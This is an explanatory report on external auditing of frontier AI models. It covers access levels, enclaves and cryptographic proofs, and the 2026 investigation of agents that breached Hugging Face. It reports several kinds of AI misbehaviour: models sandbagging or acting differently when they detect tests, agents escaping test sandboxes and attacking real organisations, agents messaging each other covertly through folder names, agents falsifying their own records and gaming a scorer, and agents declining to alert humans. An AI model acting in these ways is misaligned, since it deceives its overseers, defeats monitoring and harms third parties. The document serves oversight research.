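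That is still a poor score, but training on a single correct example restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, which is why the team struggled to tell the honest and sandbagging models apart. To judge how dangerous a model could be, an auditor needs to see its full abilities, but often doesn't need to know whether it was hiding them. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models' abilities may be easier to restore than those of a model that had come to sandbag on its own.

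All of these games use artificial faults, and how researchers install a fault can change the result. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 small models that had been deliberately trained to follow hidden decision rules, and trained new versions with the same rules by a gentler method. The originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. The more general ability the new versions recovered, the more one white-box tool tended to improve at revealing the rule. Tests on damaged models may therefore make white-box tools look worse than they are. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves traces in a small part of the model, which could make an artificial fault easier to find than a natural one. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

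### When the model recognises the test

The case for white-box access has changed since 2024 because newer models often recognise that they are being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this evaluation awareness can make black-box results misleading, since a model that suspects a test may behave worse with real users. It concludes that evaluators should assume awareness is always present and always affects black-box results.

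Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who saw only the model's normal behaviour would have underestimated o3's tendency to act covertly.

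A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's analysis of the activations put unspoken awareness at 6.5%. If the second figure is right, an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

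Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safety measures. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to as well. Apollo Research earns money from such evaluations, so it has a financial interest in getting this access, but the o3 result is hard to dismiss.

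The transfer results weaken one part of this argument. The 6.5% figure depends on a detector for awareness, which nobody can check by observing awareness directly. A detector built from one set of prompts might miss awareness that takes another form, or respond to something else that tends to go with tests, just as the lie detectors seem to have responded to traces of an instruction. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it is dealing with real users. Apollo Research may be right that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it changes answers, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade white-box detectors.

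Experiments that change a model and then observe its behavior are more reliable. An auditor who edits the reasoning and sees covert actions nearly double doesn't need a detector that works on every kind of lie, but she does need to know that her edit changed only what she intended. In *AuditBench*, a tool that pushed models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Suppressing awareness could also have side effects.

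The o3 experiment also didn't require white-box access in the strict sense. It required access to the raw reasoning and a way to edit it, which is much more than an ordinary account provides but need not include the activations. Evaluation awareness is therefore a strong reason to let auditors intervene in a model, but a weaker reason to require that they can read its activations, at least until detectors work on behaviour they weren't built for.

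### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels to describe these arrangements more precisely. Each level includes everything in the one before. The researchers match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, earlier versions, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen goal, direct access to the filters |
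| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safety measures, claims about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings used in deployment | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in abilities | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

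Even AL1 gives auditors far more access than a customer gets. They can use a version without safety training to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and turn off the filters to see whether the model or a filter is stopping a request. Both address complaints from 2024 without exposing any of the model's internals.

Apollo Research asks for raw reasoning and model versions with fewer safety measures (both AL1), fine-tuning (AL2) and full activations (AL3). Charnock and colleagues believed in January 2026 that developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evidence from the games also suggests that AL2 would be a good place to start, since fine-tuning helped the sandbagging team more than reading activations did.

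Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They argue that an auditor with the full training data would still struggle to find a backdoor (a fault that a secret trigger sets off) from the model's answers alone. Goyal and colleagues found rates at which access, data and computing can substitute for one another, but only for some tasks and over some ranges. No number of queries helped a probe that received only the verdict to detect a dishonest developer. A rule that required only "white-box access" would give a fairness auditor more than she needs, and would not give a fraud investigator the staff or time to use it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify the full combination of access and resources for each kind of audit.

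### Open-weight models

An auditor with enough computing power has white-box access to any open-weight model, and no developer can withdraw that access or log what she does. She also knows which model she is testing because she is running it herself.

Hardware is an obstacle for an auditor who downloads a model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25. Fine-tuning takes more memory, although some methods reduce the amount by training only a small set of added weights. Downloading the weights also doesn't give the auditor outside-the-box access.

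Even so, most white-box auditing research uses open-weight models. Goyal and colleagues did not need permission to examine the four language models they studied. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues have published the models from their auditing games, so any team with the hardware can practise on them or check the results. Publishing weights spreads the ability to audit more widely than any other way of giving access to a model's internals.

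But it spreads that ability for models behind the frontier. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the models used in the research are further behind. Goyal and colleagues, writing in November 2026, ran their largest tests on models from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, was also the basis of the main *AuditBench* models and of both sandbagging models in the final game run by Taylor and colleagues. None of these would count as a frontier model under the twelve-month definition.

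Findings also don't carry over reliably from one model to another, even among models of similar age. In the lie-detection task, a probe given only the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma, so someone who had studied only Gemma might conclude that access hardly matters. A closed frontier model may differ from all four in its size, its training and how often it detects a test, and it comes with filters and hidden instructions that no download includes.

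Auditors can use open-weight models to find attacks to try on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. An auditor with an ordinary account can do the same, and if the attack works, she has found a real fault in the closed model without anyone's permission. If it fails, the closed model may still have the underlying weakness.

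## Giving deep access at a distance without giving away the model

Developers withhold deep access to closed models mainly because they can't recall copied weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A developer can cancel an account as soon as it notices misuse, but Meta could do nothing about the copies. Weights are also expensive to produce. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted a growing number of statements that tie the security of weights to national security.

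Another reason is that evaluators often need versions of a model without its safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI tested these "helpful-only" versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anyone who stole an evaluator's key to such a version could get help that no customer can.

Even internal signals can reveal parts of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such signals to recover some of a model's parameters, though they think API access reduces this risk.

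Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Test questions that an auditor sends through an ordinary API may end up in the training data for the developer's next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it covered. Government tests may also contain facts about weapons that officials don't want a company to see.

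### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together developers, evaluators and security specialists to list what can go wrong when outsiders get access. Hurel and colleagues published the results in May 2026, after three online workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They name seven risks:

| Risk | What happens | Their example |
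|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek may have trained its own models on OpenAI's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | A former Google employee charged with stealing plans for AI data centres |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | WormGPT, a criminal tool built on an open model |
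| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards of an unaltered model | A flaw that let a hostile email extract private data through Microsoft's Copilot |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | The LLaMA leak |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a key or password | Stolen chatbot tokens that opened the data of Salesforce customers |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the period agreed | A contractor's open folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models |

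The taskforce's access–risk matrix rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to these risks and to the real-world harm that may follow from them. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without the access, medium if the access helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

Ordinary querying gets a medium rating for model theft because a thief can send many prompts and train a copy on the answers. Permission to read the model's internals gets a high rating because a thief could use it to copy the weights directly. For model manipulation, querying gets no rating because a user who only sends prompts can't change the model. Permission to write to the internals gets a high rating because someone could use it to remove safety controls or plant a backdoor.

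Some of the ratings are less useful to a developer deciding what to allow. Querying has a high rating for safety bypass, but every customer can already query the model, so a developer gains little by refusing an auditor the same access. The category for reading internals combines activations with weights. In the lie-detection experiments described earlier, one layer's activations gave nearly all the benefit, yet a request for only those activations gets the same high rating for theft as a request for the whole model.

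Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Few of their examples involve evaluators, and only the LLaMA leak involves a model that got out after its developer had shared it with outside researchers. Meta had given those researchers the weights, which none of the methods below requires.

### Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on site, where the developer keeps full control of the weights. They consider this unfeasible for now, because no international body oversees AI and governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. They therefore review ways to secure remote evaluations, and classify threats by the attacker's resources and how deliberate the attack is. An evaluator who accidentally posts her API key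 online ranks lowest on both scales, and a government that breaks into the evaluator's network ranks highest. Making keys expire after a week helps a lot against accidental leaks but very little against a government break-in.

The simplest of these methods is a research API through which the developer reviews and runs the auditor's own program, as Shevlane suggested. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, first tried this approach with social media companies. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes its 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to develop their code with. After Dailymotion approved the code, the code ran on the real data, which the researchers never saw. They found that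 the recommendation algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The same approach could give auditors white-box access without giving them the weights. Suppose an auditor wants to run a lie detector on 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number she would have to download about 25 gigabytes of activations. If the developer runs her detector on its own servers, it only has to send back 3,000 scores, which reveal far less about the model.

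If she does need the raw activations, the developer can limit the connection's speed, as Tlaie and Farrell suggest. At one megabyte per second, her 25 gigabytes would take seven hours. A thief copying a model with a trillion weights would need 23 days, which would give the developer time to notice.

The weakness of this method is that the auditor has to trust the developer. She can't tell whether her program ran on the right model, or whether anyone changed the results. The developer also sees her code, and usually her test questions, and can refuse to run any of it. The developer, in turn, has to rely on its own review to catch code that extracts more information than it appears to. Researchers already use such a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, to study the internals of large open-weight models, where neither side has much to keep secret.

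### A secret test in a secret model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can extract. The chip also uses a secret number built in at the factory to sign a hash of the software running inside the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Anyone can check this signed hash, called an attestation, against certificates from the chip's manufacturer.

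Trask and colleagues use an enclave to run what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties request an attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads her questions and her own code.
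4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of it, provided that a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

The developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. Three teams have tried something like this with language models:

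| Trial | Participants | Model and test | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic, AISI, OpenMined | GPT-2 on five public biology questions | Under two hours |
| 2025 | University of Cambridge | Compressed Llama 3.1 8B on three public benchmarks | 48 times the price per token of an ordinary GPU |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on two private sets of harmful prompts | Under 5% extra computing, according to NVIDIA |

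The first trial was a rehearsal with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and both the model and the questions were already public. Anthropic could also read AISI's evaluation code, though not the questions. The partners' own account, OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, says the practical feasibility of such methods is unproven. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial had not protected anything confidential.

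*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) aims to show that an enclave can prove which model an auditor tested. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model, the test and the score. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the record before answering. This would solve the quiet substitution problem described earlier, but only if the developer also served its customers from enclaves.

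Their prototype was slow because the enclaves they used had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At that speed, an auditor would take 94 days to generate the 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure, though the answers would cost only about $870. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, and the enclave only roughly doubled the price. The team also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. An audit of a compressed model is only an approximate guide to the model that customers use.

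The 2026 trial was the first in which both sides had something to keep secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August. AVERI tested the model with prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, had never shown these prompts to any model. Singapore's institute used its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

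The model was the cheapest in a family that Google released in 2025, though the partners call it "frontier-class". It ran on a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. The largest models would need many linked enclaves, which Trask and colleagues list as future work. They report no test scores, and their 5% figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not their own measurements.

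The trial also gave weaker protection than the design is meant to provide. Normally, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to break an enclave. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the service that checked the attestation. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and the team decided replacing it would be too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew this when it went ahead with the trial. The evaluators' prompts were probably much safer than in an ordinary API call, but the evaluators still had to rely partly on Google not to look at them.

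The trial also didn't give anyone deep access. AVERI sent prompts and read answers, as any customer can. In principle, an evaluator could upload code that reads activations, and the enclave would hide both the code's purpose and the weights. Nobody has yet reported doing this with a closed model.

Enclaves also require both sides to trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' chips so that people can choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one maker's chips could expose the weights and the questions. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' sessions logged and reviewed, which helps to catch a thief or a careless tester, but a developer can't review prompts that an enclave hides from it.

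### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs could show which model produced an answer, without requiring special hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the auditor's prompt and attaches a proof that the answer came from those weights. The strongest kind, a zero-knowledge proof, reveals nothing else about the weights. The auditor can check the proof on her own computer and doesn't have to trust the developer or a chipmaker.

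Proving a model's output is extremely slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 15 days, and 30,000 such answers would take one machine more than 1,200 years. For a faster system and a 13-billion-parameter model, *DiFR* repeats an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The 23-day figure may be too high, because a developer could reuse some of that work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which develops proofs about how a model was trained, notes that a developer has to commit to released weights only once.

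Newer methods save time by proving less or by dividing the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the calculations along a path through the network. The developer can commit to a whole run of the 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, and the auditor can verify the proof in 12 milliseconds. The older system it was compared with took 388 seconds to prove a run and more than two seconds to verify it. But the new proof includes some of the model's weights, so a developer would have to limit how many proofs it gave out. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work, but it reports proof sizes only for layers up to 768 numbers wide, less than a tenth of the width of Llama 3.3 70B.

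None of these methods is close to working on a frontier model. Even *zkLLMPoT*, which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, estimates its times by adding up the times of separate operations tested on artificial data. A perfect proof would show that the committed model gave the answer, but not that customers get the same model or that the auditor asked the right questions. The developer would also still see every prompt unless it combined the proof with an enclave.

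*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar guarantees into the hardware that trains and runs models. A developer could then prove that it had run a given safety test at regular intervals during training, something no outside auditor can check today. This would be much faster than cryptography, but everyone would again have to trust the hardware.

### Tests that reached real systems

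All of these methods protect the model from people. Several accidents in 2026 raised the opposite problem, in which models under test acted on computers outside the test. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions Anthropic's review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The same month, agents OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

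On 23 July, Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations of its models. In its end-of-August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had also paused some of its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

One possible lesson is that spreading testing among many organisations is unsafe. Each new evaluator adds a network that the developer can't inspect and staff it hasn't trained. Suppose one test set-up in 50 has a gap through which a model could reach the internet. Among 20 set-ups, the chance that at least one has a gap is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

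But the chance is the same if the developer builds all 20 itself. Spreading the tests across organisations adds to the danger only if outsiders make more mistakes or if more tests take place overall. The 2026 record doesn't show that outsiders are more careless. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself, and Anthropic evidently thought that its own training environments needed attention too. UK AISI, which has more staff and money than almost any other evaluator, also had to change the security of its tests, and its post of 1 October describes work that remains. These set-ups are probably hard to get right, and any organisation can get them wrong. Nobody has published how many tests each organisation ran, so we can't compare their accident rates.

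Outside testing may still have a disadvantage. A developer can close a gap in its own set-up the day it finds it, but it has to contact every outside evaluator and wait for each to check theirs. The developer and the evaluator may also each assume that the other has closed off the network. This may be why Anthropic stopped all external cyber evaluations at once rather than one by one. The halt also showed how much remote testing depends on the developer, since one company's decision affected even evaluators that had done nothing wrong.

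The RUSI matrix would not have helped much with these incidents. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own, but they concentrate on theft, misuse and mistakes by people. An enclave with no outside connection might have contained the models, and Trask and colleagues speculate that such an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its test environment. But a realistic cyber test needs a network and targets to attack.

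Testing models on simulated targets avoids much of the danger. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that others rely on) without being asked. AISI had simulated the whole environment, so it could observe this without putting real organisations at risk. Evaluators in any country could do the same, though a convincing simulation takes skill to build, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

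### Who can meet the security requirements

Hurel and colleagues recommend safeguards that include background checks on evaluators' staff, hardware security keys, rules for storing transcripts, and a compulsory assessment of each evaluator's security before it gets access. Brundage and colleagues describe clean rooms, which are isolated environments for handling sensitive material, and clean teams, whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

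Each of these measures is reasonable, but together they favour large organisations. Suppose they cost $200,000 a year. That is 0.4% of the budget of an institute with $50 million, but a university group with $300,000 would have to spend two-thirds of its money before testing anything. A group of four people may also find it hard to set up a clean team. And if a developer requires evaluators to withstand attacks by foreign governments, it will probably rule out nearly everyone except governments. Trask and colleagues observe that access to frontier weights already tends to go to evaluators with deep relationships with the developer, such as its employees.

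This problem is worse for countries that have no part in setting the rules. Participants at a RUSI event in May called for involvement beyond Western institutions, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. A developer may reasonably want to know more about an unfamiliar laboratory in Lagos than about AISI, but the laboratory will have fewer ways to reassure it.

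Enclaves and research APIs could give more people access because they reduce the need to trust the auditor. If she can't copy the weights, it matters much less whether she is dishonest or someone has stolen her password. The Singapore test is a promising example. An institute in a country without its own frontier developer ran secret prompts on a closed American model, and neither side had to reveal its secrets. But it was a government institute working with a willing company. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. That work is also easier for an organisation with lawyers and engineers. Standard contracts would help, as would a public library of analyses that a developer had already approved and any auditor could run without a new review.

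For large models, research APIs are likely to be useful soonest because they can run on the servers a developer already has. Beers and Toner argue that AI companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. Their claim is too strong for enclaves, which nobody has yet shown to work on the largest models, but more convincing for a request to run a small program on one layer's activations and send back the scores. However, in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner could still turn down any question. Beers and Toner want legislation that would require companies to allow important research they would prefer to refuse.

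## What an auditor gains by being on site

A research API can run an auditor's program only on models the developer has connected to it. Developers never connect some of their models to anything outside the company, and some of the facts an auditor needs aren't in any model.

### What a query can't show

Outside testers usually get a finished model shortly before its release, but a model can develop undesirable behavior during the months of training before that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, because the problem began much earlier in development.

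Other models never go on sale, so customers cannot test them. About 95% of the agents in that breach ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

Even with a model that everyone can use, an auditor sees only her own conversations. The company's logs also record what the model did for other people, and what it did as an agent during days of unsupervised work. She can use them to learn how the model has behaved when nobody was testing it.

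A published safety report gives the company's conclusion, but often not the arguments behind it. If two of the five people who ran the tests thought the model wasn't ready, an outsider may never hear about it, and she can't find out by prompting the model.

An auditor also cannot learn from querying a model whether staff follow written procedures. A company's policy may require a monitoring program to check everything its agents do, and she can read that policy from anywhere. But she needs to see the records and talk to the people on duty to learn whether the monitor covers every team's agents and whether anyone responds to its alerts.

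Companies can share some of this material remotely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a check of one of Anthropic's risk reports, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to information about how they used and monitored AI. A company could provide all of this over a network connection, but it would choose what to send, and the auditor may have no way of knowing what it left out.

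### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how much an incomplete package can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages by writing them as folder names. Agents that used this method to communicate went on to attack Hugging Face.

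On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

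The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI asked for the last visit. METR took no fee, though it accepted free API credits.

On the first visit, they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and got another 200 or so, along with the message board's 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. They couldn't tell how much of the attack the transcripts covered.

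On their second visit, the auditors found a way to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the auditors could find the author of only three. With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about five points. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

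For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the board's address and found 1,196. With the earlier transcripts, this made about 1,300, from agents that had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The fuller set changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had falsified their own records. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

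METR reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

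Remote testing of OpenAI's public models could not have shown this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, accounted for the remaining 5% or so of the agents. A customer might have caught it cheating on an impossible task, but would have had to guess that hundreds of agents could organise themselves if they found a way to communicate. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its logs, but not the agents' reasons for it.

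It's less clear how much being in the building mattered. OpenAI could technically have sent the transcript files, and the investigators could have interviewed staff by video. They did much of the writing elsewhere. Coming to the office was mostly a condition for seeing the material. OpenAI allowed only 30 raw excerpts of reasoning in the public report, so it probably would not have sent out more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

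Being on site also let the investigators speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and ask how a dataset had been put together while they were working on it. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on the board. An auditor working only from documents might never have thought to ask about that training.

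The investigators still needed computing power when they worked on site. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, a person would need about 250 hours to read one and more than 160 working years to read them all, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $22,000 per investigator per day on site. OpenAI turned off the filters that had been interfering with the work and raised the speed limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At an average of 5 million tokens per transcript, one pass through all of them would then take 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

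But one AI reader overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

### What presence did not give them

Goyal and colleagues correctly point out that the investigators could not query the main model and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public. But OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

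The investigators still faced a serious limit because they couldn't query the model. The transcripts showed what the agents did, but the investigators couldn't rerun the agents under different conditions to check, for instance, whether they would still have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable. An auditor with remote access to the model and no transcripts could have run that experiment, but wouldn't have known to try it.

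The agreement also excluded important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The period under review ended on 13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems after that date and had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to the news site The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation, including a search for the training runs responsible, could take weeks or months.

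The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to know what to ask for, and OpenAI had to agree to provide it. On 3 August they proposed collecting a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because assembling the rest would take too long. OpenAI reversed that decision after the investigators' check showed how much was missing.

The auditors also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the auditors changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stand by their conclusions, but say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. Researchers who buy access as ordinary customers have less reason to worry about being invited back.

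### From visitors to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator stays much longer, so she can follow a problem from the first worrying test result to the meeting where managers discuss it, and then check whether the engineers carried out the managers' decision.

METR and Redwood tried a small version at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, partly at the same time as the inquiry. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and lent them devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had weaker disclosure rights than in the Hugging Face inquiry, because they couldn't independently disclose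 what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the company give independent evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish their key findings without its editorial control. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Both companies later signed the White House accord, which includes a general commitment to independent evaluation.

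Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

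### Who controls the findings

Agreeing on what evaluators could publish was harder. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over publication as late as the 5th. By the 8th, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can say if it has made major redactions.

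A company has more control over an evaluator's report if it must approve the report than if it can only redact it. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring is inadequate and gives three examples. A company that can only redact may remove the examples, but the report will still include the conclusion and a note that something is missing. A company that has to approve the report can delay the conclusion as well.

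Even a right to redact can let a company withhold too much, because the same facts are often both trade secrets and evidence of danger. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details could help a rival, but they would also help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's other models are likely to behave the same way.

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry what they learn to competitors. Reuters described two measures under discussion: having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since someone who has spent months inside a company could save a rival a lot of time. But few organisations can do this work, and if each could serve only one company, nobody could compare companies from the inside. METR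 has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals rather than whole organisations.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter from evaluators that set out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

### Three dismissals

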